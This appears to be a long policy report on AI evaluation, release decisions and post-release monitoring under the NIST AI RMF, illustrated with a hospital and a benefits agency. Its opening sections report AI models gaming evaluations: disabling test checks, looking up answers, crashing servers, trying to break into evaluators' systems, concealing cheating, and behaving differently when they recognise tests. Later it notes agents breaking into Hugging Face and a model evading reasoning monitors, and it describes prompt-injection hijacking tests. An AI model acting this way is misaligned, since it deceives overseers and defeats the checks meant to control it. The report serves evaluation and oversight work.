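CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cases of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, regardless of the model's intention. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring software without solving the problem.

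| Benchmark | What the models did | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that would have failed them | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

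These figures are lower bounds. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models reviewed each log against a list of known tricks and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case when the average rating was at least 5, so a different cut-off would have changed the totals. Most of the rates are too small to alter a ranking, but the 4.8% rate could.

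More recent models tried to cheat more often than those percentages might suggest. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4, one of the five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, at 14.1%. The British figures count attempts while CAISI's count successes, so comparing them does not show how much cheating has grown.

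A set-up error made one British test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results.

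The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work NIST describes, gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that the more capable models cheated more. UK AISI found no clear trend and thinks training methods matter more. The two groups used different tasks, so both could be right, and a buyer should ask for the cheating rate of the particular model.

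Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
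| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmarks and the long-term trend. If it had published only the first row, readers would have seen an ordinary-looking interval without knowing how much it depended on one scoring decision.

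### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently because it has recognized that it is being tested. Research from 2025, reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models could often recognize tests and that larger models were better at it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to near American levels within months.

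Anthropic uses tools that read its models' internal states to look for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the company's figures for its automated audits. Awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. That is a serious gap, because the 43% figure alone does not show whether the audits make the model look much safer than it is, slightly safer or even less safe.

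A small experiment suggests that test results can make a model look better behaved than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, used one task for this comparison and calls the findings very tentative.

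OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

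Readers therefore have no standard correction to apply to a score. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the error can go either way because a model may behave well when it is being watched, or badly when it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

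A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such mentions extremely rare in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because models do not always reveal what they have noticed. Evaluators should report any mentions but should not be reassured by their absence.

The hospital can best protect itself by making its tests look like ordinary work. It can send the test letters through the usual fax queue, mixed with harmless ones, and use realistic patient names instead of "Test Patient 7". For the hidden instructions, it should avoid crude wording that no real forger would use.

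### Checking the tests and recording the gaps

The hospital could check its own tests, as Measure 2.13 requires, by planting 20 wrong doses among the drafts without telling the pharmacists who grade them. If the pharmacists find 17, the grading catches about 85% of errors. A clean result on 3,000 letters would then be consistent with a dangerous-draft rate as high as about 0.12%, rather than 0.1%, and the hospital would need about 3,530 letters to support its original limit. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 62%, so a careful hospital would plant more.

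The hospital's record of unmeasured risks under Measure 1.1 might contain these entries:

| Not measured | Reason | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A secret trigger in the language model | The vendor will not disclose its training data | A report from an assessor with inside access |
| Errors with rarely prescribed drugs | Only 12 real letters | More letters from other hospitals |
| Attackers who keep trying for months | The testers had 15 days | A longer test, repeated each year |
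| Whether the assistant recognises test letters | The hospital cannot see inside the model | A comparison with its drafts in real use |

Each entry needs an owner and a date for another attempt. The list of gaps should appear next to the scores in the board report, because a director who sees three passes and no list will probably assume that the hospital tested everything.

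## Deciding on mitigation and release

The hospital's board now has the test scores, their margins of error and a list of what nobody measured. It has to decide which risks to reduce, how to do so, and whether to use the assistant on the wards. In the AI RMF these decisions belong to Manage 1, the first category of the Manage function.

### Manage 1.1 to 1.4

NIST lists the release decision first, as Manage 1.1, but the board can make it only after working through Manage 1.2 to 1.4. The decision depends on whether the assistant serves its purpose as well as on whether it is safe. If nurses need as long to check a draft as they once needed to write the order, the hospital gains nothing from the assistant, and even a small risk is too much. Under Manage 2.1, the board also considers alternatives without AI, such as a form in which doctors type the dose.

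Under Manage 1.2, the hospital ranks its risks by impact, likelihood, and "available resources or methods". The last criterion is easy to abuse, since a serious risk can rank low merely because it is expensive to fix. It is safer to rank the risks by harm and consider cost only when choosing between mitigations. One mitigation may also address several risks. A maximum-dose check in the pharmacy software would stop many overdoses whether a smudged fax, a forger or a tired doctor caused them, so the hospital should probably build it before paying for better handwriting recognition.

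Manage 1.3 offers four responses to a high-priority risk:

| Response | What the hospital might do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Add the maximum-dose check | Wrong drugs, and wrong doses below the maximum |
| Transfer | Buy insurance, or make the vendor liable for the model's errors | All of the risk to the patient |
| Avoid | Keep handwritten letters away from the assistant | The mistakes staff make when they write those orders themselves |
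| Accept | Release the assistant with its measured error rate | Up to 10 dangerous doses a year |

Transferring a risk makes someone else pay for an accident, but it makes the accident less likely only if the vendor improves its model to avoid paying. When a hospital's board transfers a patient safety risk, it therefore mostly protects the hospital's money.

NIST also lists types of control, including detective controls, which reveal a failure, and recovery controls, which repair the damage. An alert about unusual doses is a detective control. If it arrives after the nurse has given the drug, the hospital will learn of the overdose too late to prevent it.

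Manage 1.4 covers documenting residual risk, which NIST defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this definition could exclude what remains of a risk that the hospital has reduced but not removed, so the record should state what is left after each mitigation. For nurses, "about one draft in 1,000 may contain a dangerous dose, and more if the letter is handwritten" would be a more useful entry than "some errors may occur".

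The AI RMF has no rule for a system that meets two pass marks and misses the third. The simplest rule is to require every pass mark, as China's chatbot standard does. A good score on smudged faxes does not protect a patient whose order a forger has altered. If the assistant misses a mark, the board can still release it for a narrower use where it passes. The release condition must be something an outsider could check, such as "typed letters only, until the assistant passes on 3,000 handwritten ones", rather than "staff should take care with handwriting".

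If the board ignores all this and releases the assistant, nobody can stop it under the AI RMF alone. Some governments have added checkpoints where someone has the authority to block a release.

### The federal gate: M-25-21

US federal agencies have less freedom than the hospital. M-25-21, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets minimum practices for agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. It replaced a Biden-era memo, M-24-10, in April 2025.

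A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This applies even if a human approves the decision. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the classification by having an official approve every output unread.

Before deploying such a system, the agency has to test it and plan how to mitigate its risks. If the agency cannot see the vendor's model or data, it must test the system another way, such as by querying the service or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The agency also writes an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment. The person who accepts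 the risk receives those comments before signing.

The signature is the main improvement over Manage 1.1 because it records who made the decision. But the memo doesn't specify acceptable error rates, so the agency still sets its own pass marks.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices, which took them to April 2026. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. There are two ways round the practices:

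- **A waiver.** The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, has to recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary, as far as the law allows.
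- **A pilot.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The same chief AI officer must also promote AI across the agency, and so has a reason to be generous with both. The memo also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a programme's results accept its risks. That official knows the programme best but also gains most from a launch. The public summaries are the main safeguard against these conflicts of interest, because outsiders can at least count the waivers and read the reasons for them. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems.

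### Canada's levels and China's filing

Canada ties the seniority of the approver to the stakes. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The government has revised the directive several times since 2019. In its original form the levels worked like this:

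| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Who makes the final decision on a case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board |

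A department therefore could not approve its own system at the top level. M-25-21 has no such restriction, so a federal agency can approve even its most serious uses itself.

The weak point is the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. A department that reports enough mitigations gets a 15% deduction from its score. A system that scores 55% starts in Level III, but the deduction moves it down to Level II, where the deputy head no longer has to approve it. This makes sense if the mitigations work, but the department claims the deduction by describing them, which is much weaker evidence than testing them.

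Under interim measures that took effect in China in August 2023, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The question banks and refusal tests in GB/T 45654-2025 supply much of the evidence. Officials can examine the material, try the service themselves and require the provider to fix it, so in practice filing works much like licensing. A company that builds on a model that has already been filed can usually go through a simpler registration.

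Of these release requirements, China's leaves developers the least freedom to decide on release by themselves. But it focuses on what chatbots tell the public rather than on dangers such as hacking, which the American state laws address.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026. All three acts require large developers to publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026).

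The developer writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them, but no state official has to approve a release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. In support of this approach, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI develops too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers do best to begin with disclosure duties.

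New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators replaced that ban with duties close to California's.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists penalties of at most $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. California's framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is at most 0.2% of their revenue for a year. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision about a major launch, although a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might.

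Illinois added a requirement that developers have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This addition is the part most likely to matter for a release decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Until 2028, none of the three states requires an outsider to check whether a developer followed its own rules. Even after that, because the audits are annual, auditors may not review a bad release decision until months after launch.

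### How the company frameworks scored

These laws can only be as strict as the company frameworks they rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

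The researchers' ideal is an if-then rule. The company first states the most risk it will accept. It then sets a required level of protection for each level of dangerous capability, and commits to pausing development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection. An outsider who knew the test results could then predict the decision.

Few of the frameworks allow such a prediction. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking a promise.

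Most companies also had no independent person who could reject a decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a careful company may do more than it promises. A company could also reasonably dispute the standard, because scoring involves judgment and the ideal comes from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. The comparison between companies is harder to dispute. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so competitors have already made many of the missing commitments.

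Together with the state laws, these findings suggest that companies have a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague unless regulators or auditors push for precise terms. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a measured threshold.

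### Claude Mythos Preview

Two decisions from 2026 show how companies use their frameworks under pressure. In the first, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but declined to make it generally available.

During training, Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, which it had never done before, before letting staff widely use an early version of the model. Staff began using the model on 24 February. In tests it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

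Anthropic's written policy did not require the restriction, and executives made this cautious choice outside the process they had built for such decisions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks remained low. It reached separate conclusions on known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. None of these categories covers hacking, which was the main reason for holding the model back.

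This is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows that a policy can prevent only the dangers its writers listed. A less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model without breaking a rule. Anthropic also acknowledged that its capability judgments rely increasingly on subjective assessment, because the model had reached the top score on many of the tests that give clear results.

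In the terms of Manage 1.3, the company avoided the risk of general release and accepted the smaller risk of limited release. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, all for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes wider release conditional on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. The company planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

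Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic decided that it had the safeguards it needed and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one is triggered, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Vetted defenders received the same model under the name Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards removed.

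The evidence for the classifiers was fairly strong. Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of attacks in a public bounty programme without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request. But UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the release decision depend on how well the company monitors its users afterwards.

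Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time and so cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A hospital whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have needed its fallback for more than two weeks because of an outage that no test of the model could have predicted.

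### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, the company was testing a model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided |
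|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra |

The best step OpenAI describes in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was its first, when it acted without proof of danger because it could not rule the danger out. The hospital applies the same principle when it judges a score by the worst rate consistent with the data.

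OpenAI considered two ways Astra could do harm. A criminal might misuse it, or it might take unauthorised action by itself. OpenAI's agents had recently taken such unauthorised action when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, after which OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but 8.5% of the forbidden requests still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI depends on classifiers and monitors as further safeguards. Models can also often recognise tests, which weakens the evidence from the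 second result.

The company wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it published no figure for the residual risk and no threshold that the safeguards had to reach. Readers can see that the evidence became more favourable, but they cannot tell how close the decision was or what result would have led the company to decide against release.

OpenAI disclosed one reason for doubt. Astra's release relies partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning and stop suspicious actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's answer is that Astra is also less inclined to break rules. That may be true, but the monitors are meant to catch rule-breaking if OpenAI is wrong about this.

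Like Anthropic, OpenAI released a restricted model to everyone and kept the strongest version, which had fewer restrictions, for a few vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning to broad release, and no outside body had to agree that this was long enough.

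### A worked case: the benefits assistant

Suppose a US federal agency wants an assistant that answers questions about benefits and can change a claimant's address. The agency expects it to give 50,000 answers a day. The figures in this example are invented.

The agency treats the assistant as high-impact under M-25-21 because wrong advice or a diverted payment could leave someone unable to pay rent. Before testing, it sets three limits and decides to judge each result by its upper 95% bound rather than its average.

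| Risk | Limit | First result | Upper bound | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when testers reword the questions | 3 points | 2.1 points on 1,000 questions | 3.5 points | No |
| Hijacking through hidden instructions | 1% of tries | 6 of 300 (2%) | 3.9% | No |
| Harmful advice | 0.5% of answers | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 0.46% | Yes |

When the testers reworded 1,000 questions, 35 correct answers became wrong and 14 wrong ones became correct, a net drop in accuracy of 2.1 points (interval 0.7 to 3.5). The true drop is probably below 3 points, but the agency had committed to requiring stronger evidence than this.

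Its test plan allowed one larger test after an unclear result. The answers change in the same proportions on 4,000 new questions, so the drop is again 2.1 points. The larger sample narrows the interval to 1.4 to 2.8 points, so the assistant now passes, although it has not improved. Allowing a second test makes it more likely that an assistant will pass by chance. If the true drop were exactly 3 points, the chance of passing at least once would rise from 2.5% to almost 5%.

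In the hijacking test, the testers hid instructions in documents that claimants upload, and six of 300 attempts changed an address. A thief could use such a change to receive another person's benefit card. The measured rate of 2% is twice the limit, so more testing would not help and the agency has to change the system.

It adds a confirmation step, so a new address takes effect only after the claimant approves it through the phone number already on file. The testers, who know about the new step, write 300 new attacks, and none succeeds. The upper bound is just under 1.0%, which narrowly passes, since a single success would have raised it to about 1.6%. But the step clearly works, because if the true rate were still 2%, the chance of all 300 attacks failing would be about 0.2%.

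The step also causes a new problem for claimants who have lost their phone or changed their number. People who move often may be the most likely to have done so. The agency sends claimants with this problem to a staffed office and counts how many go there.

Even a 1% hijacking rate could be serious for victims, because an attacker who tried 1,000 accounts once each could change 10 addresses. The agency therefore also writes to the old address after every change and waits two weeks before mailing a card to the new one. These measures give victims time to object, though they don't lower the hijacking rate.

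**Harmful advice.** The agency counts an answer as harmful if following it could cost the claimant money or a right, for example by giving the wrong deadline for an appeal. The assistant gave four harmful answers in 2,000, which puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers at 0.46%, so it passes on this criterion.

That pass depends on the agency's use of a one-sided bound, which puts the full 5% chance of error on the high side. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval would be 0.51%, which would fail. Both methods are legitimate, so a team that chose between them after seeing the four harmful answers could have picked the one that gave the result it wanted.

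A larger problem is the number of people affected. At 50,000 answers a day, a rate of 0.2% means 100 harmful answers a day. The 0.5% limit, which was set without considering the number of answers, would have allowed 250.

The board should record that the assistant passed, rather than rewrite the limit now and declare that the assistant failed. It should then answer the wider question in Manage 1.1, which is whether to proceed. It might also ask how often the agency's telephone staff give harmful advice. If they do so in 0.4% of calls, the assistant could be an improvement even with 100 bad answers a day. Nobody has measured the staff's rate, so the board cannot assume that the assistant would be an improvement.

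### The decision and its pause rule

The board releases the assistant with conditions:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Volume | At most 2,000 answers a day |
| Review | Trained staff check 1,400 answers a week, chosen at random |
| Pause | 14 or more harmful answers in one week's review |
| Residual risk: advice | About 4 harmful answers a day, possibly 9 |
| Residual risk: hijacking | Up to 1% of attempts, with a two-week delay before a card goes out |
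| Not measured | Languages other than English, and the error rate of telephone staff |
| Accepted by | The programme's director, who signs after reading the independent reviewer's comments |

The agency could have called this a pilot and asked its chief AI officer for the exemption, but it had already done the tests. Claimants given a wrong deadline would also lose their appeal even in a pilot.

The number 14 is based on how many harmful answers staff would find if 0.5% of answers, the limit, were harmful. Staff review a tenth of the week's 14,000 answers, so they would find seven harmful ones in an average week, and sometimes more by chance.

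| True rate of harmful advice | Harmful answers expected in the review | Chance of a pause in any week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.8 | Almost none |
| 0.5% | 7 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 14 | About half |
| 2% | 28 | 99.9% |

If the rate of harmful answers rose to 1%, the agency would have about a 95% chance of pausing within four weeks. Until then, the assistant would give about 140 harmful answers a week, compared with 3,500 a week at full volume. This difference is the best reason to start small.

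With a stricter threshold of 11 harmful answers, the agency would react sooner and would detect a true rate of 1% in 82% of weeks. But it would also pause an assistant whose true rate was exactly at the limit in about one week in ten, and frequent false alarms make staff less attentive. With a threshold of 14, that assistant would have nearly an even chance of running for a year without a pause.

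These figures all assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If they miss one in five, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the chance of a pause in a given week falls from about half to about a quarter. The agency should therefore plant some known harmful answers in the review, as the hospital did with its pharmacists.

The board also has to write down what would justify raising the cap, or the project team will ask for more volume after a few quiet weeks. If those weeks only confirm a harmful-answer rate of 0.2%, they do not support 50,000 answers a day, because 100 of those answers would be harmful. To serve everyone with no more than 10 harmful answers a day, the assistant would need a rate of 0.02%, and the agency would have to see about 15,000 answers in a row without a harmful one before it could rely on that figure.

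## Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal after release

The hospital tested one version of its assistant on letters from one period, with nurses who had only just learned to use it. After release, all three conditions can change, and the risk to patients can rise even if nobody modifies the assistant.

How carefully the nurses check drafts may change first. If months of good drafts make them less careful, and they catch only half of the dangerous drafts instead of nine in ten, five times as many dangerous drafts will reach patients.

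The mix of letters can change too. Suppose the hospital takes over a clinic whose doctors write by hand, so that handwritten letters rise from 10% to 30% of the total and typed ones fall from 70% to 50%. If accuracy on each type stays as the testers measured it, the share of correct drafts falls from 97.3% to 95.5%. Attackers also learn which tricks work, and the vendor may replace the language model.

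*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) says that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do.

### What the AI RMF requires after release

Under Measure 2.4, the hospital monitors the assistant and its components in production, because the drug database or the fax software can fail even when the language model works correctly.

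Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, including unforeseen risks (3.1) and risks that are hard to measure (3.2), such as junior doctors forgetting how to calculate a dose. Under Measure 3.3, users and affected people can report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation builds their feedback into its metrics. For example, a patient's complaint about a wrong dose should count in the assistant's error rate.

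Manage 2.4 requires working mechanisms, and people with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. NIST does not define the three verbs. At the hospital, a pharmacist could supersede a draft by writing the order herself. The IT team could disengage the assistant from the pharmacy software but let it keep drafting, or it could deactivate the assistant.

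Manage 4.1 covers the monitoring plan, which includes user feedback, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning. Manage 4.3 also calls for the organisation to tell affected communities about incidents and errors.

None of these entries gives a sample size, a response time or a frequency. Under Govern 1.5, the organisation decides how often to review.

### What practitioners told NIST

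NIST published the report by Rao and colleagues in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It records what practitioners find difficult about monitoring and is not a manual. NIST's testing centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add to 216.) The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the statements from both sources into six categories of monitoring.

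| Category | What it would cover at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the drafts are still correct |
| Operational | Whether the service is running and fast enough |
| Human factors | Whether nurses still read the drafts |
| Security | Whether anyone is attacking or misusing the assistant |
| Compliance | Whether its use still follows the law and the vendor's terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether patients are better off overall |

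Practitioners reported that they lacked trusted standards for any of this. They also had trouble finding correct answers to check live output against, because these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs were scattered across systems. Vendors released new features faster than customers could work out how to monitor them, and some employees used AI through personal accounts that their employers could not see. Pop-up surveys helped little, since most people ignore them and unhappy users are the most likely to answer.

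Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors. That would be a problem for the hospital, because its whole safety calculation depends on how often the nurses catch errors.

The report is good evidence that these problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are. In the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, and some chose more than one role. The literature search ended in June 2025, a year before the agent break-ins of 2026. Rao and colleagues also found no consensus on basic questions that the hospital has to answer for itself, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation.

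### What to log and how to sample

One workshop participant asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The hospital can backtrack only if it has logged the letter, the model version, the instructions and database entries that the assistant used, its draft and warnings, the nurse's changes, and the name of whoever signed. The log contains a lot of patient data, so the hospital should limit who can read it and set a date for deleting it. Under the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

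The nurses' corrections cover every draft and require no extra work, but they reveal only the errors that nurses notice. Pharmacists therefore need to check a random sample of signed drafts as well. If they checked 200 a week and the rate of dangerous drafts was at the 0.1% limit, they would find one about every five weeks. If the rate doubled, they would find one about every two and a half weeks, and it could take months to distinguish the increase from chance.

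A targeted sample finds dangerous drafts faster. If 5% of drafts are for high-risk drugs such as insulin and blood thinners, and these contain half of all dangerous drafts, then 1% of the high-risk drafts are dangerous. Checking 200 of them a week would reveal two dangerous drafts on average, instead of 0.2. But if the hospital simply pooled these with 200 other drafts, it would get a rate of about 0.5%, five times the true rate, so it must weight each group by its share of all drafts.

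To monitor the nurses, the hospital can plant wrong doses among the drafts and block them before they reach the pharmacy. If nurses catch 28 out of 40, their catch rate is about 70%, and the formula from the hospital's pass mark gives a new limit:

limit = 10 ÷ (100,000 × 0.3) ≈ 0.033%

Ward pharmacists can do the weekly checks. The chief pharmacist, who is responsible for the pass mark, should review the results every month with someone from outside the project who can ask why a result has changed.

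### Changes that trigger a new test

The hospital should decide before release which changes require a full re-test, because a project team in the middle of an upgrade tends to call every change minor.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Everything |
| New tool, such as access to patients' email | Everything, starting with a new list of what an attacker could reach |
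| New user group, such as a children's ward | Everything, with new letters and new limits |
| New wording in the assistant's instructions | A fixed set of ordinary letters and known attacks |
| New edition of the drug database | Letters about the drugs that changed |
| A year without any known change | A fresh sample of letters, and the trial with the nurses |

Giving an AI system a new tool can be more dangerous than changing its model. If an assistant can only draft orders, an attacker who hijacks it cannot make it leak a patient's record by email. Adding an email tool makes that leak possible.

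Before switching to a new model version, the hospital can run it alongside the old one. Both draft orders from the same letters, but nurses see only the old version's drafts. If the two disagree on 2% of 5,000 letters, pharmacists can start with those 100 letters instead of reading all 5,000. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so it cannot replace the full test. The hospital should also keep the old version available for a few weeks in case it has to switch back.

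### Who may stop the system

At the benefits agency, a count of harmful answers triggered a pause. The hospital needs people who can stop the assistant without waiting for a weekly count, because a patient could die if the stop comes too late, while a needless stop means some hours of extra work for staff. Any nurse should be able to stop using it for their own patients, and the pharmacist on duty should be able to switch it off for the whole hospital without calling anyone first.

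Restarting the assistant is not urgent, so the procedure should be slower. The medical director should approve the restart in writing after reading an account of what went wrong and seeing the repaired assistant pass the relevant tests.

In its guide to AI incident response, AISI Japan assumes that incidents are inevitable and warns that organisations may suspend whole systems needlessly if they can't tell how far a failure has spread. It therefore wants AI systems to be observable and containable. If the hospital's log shows that only handwritten letters are going wrong, the pharmacist can block those letters and keep using the system for everything else.

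### Retiring it without harm

Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to phase out an AI system safely, without increasing risk. Shutting down a system that people have relied on for years can increase risk.

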